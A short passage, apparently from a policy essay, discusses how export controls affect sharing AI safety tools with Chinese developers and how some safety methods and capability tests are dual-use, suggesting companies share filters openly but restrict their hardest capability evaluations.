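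Export controls are a bigger obstacle to private help than to public tools. American rules generally exempt published research and software that anyone can download, so a developer in Beijing can use Petri. Privately sharing unpublished techniques with the same developer could need a licence, and would be politically difficult even if legal. Stafford and Trager count not imposing export controls as one way to share technology, so their bargain could require the United States to relax the restrictions it uses to stay ahead of China.

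Some safety methods also make models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions helps it obey safety rules and makes it more useful to customers. A company that wants its model to be better at hacking can use the software that runs a hacking test to measure progress. SpaceXAI already treats a high score on building new versions of Grok as a strength. A leading company might therefore share a finished filter or a refusal test with everyone, but give its hardest capability tests only to evaluators who run them for the challenger and return the results.
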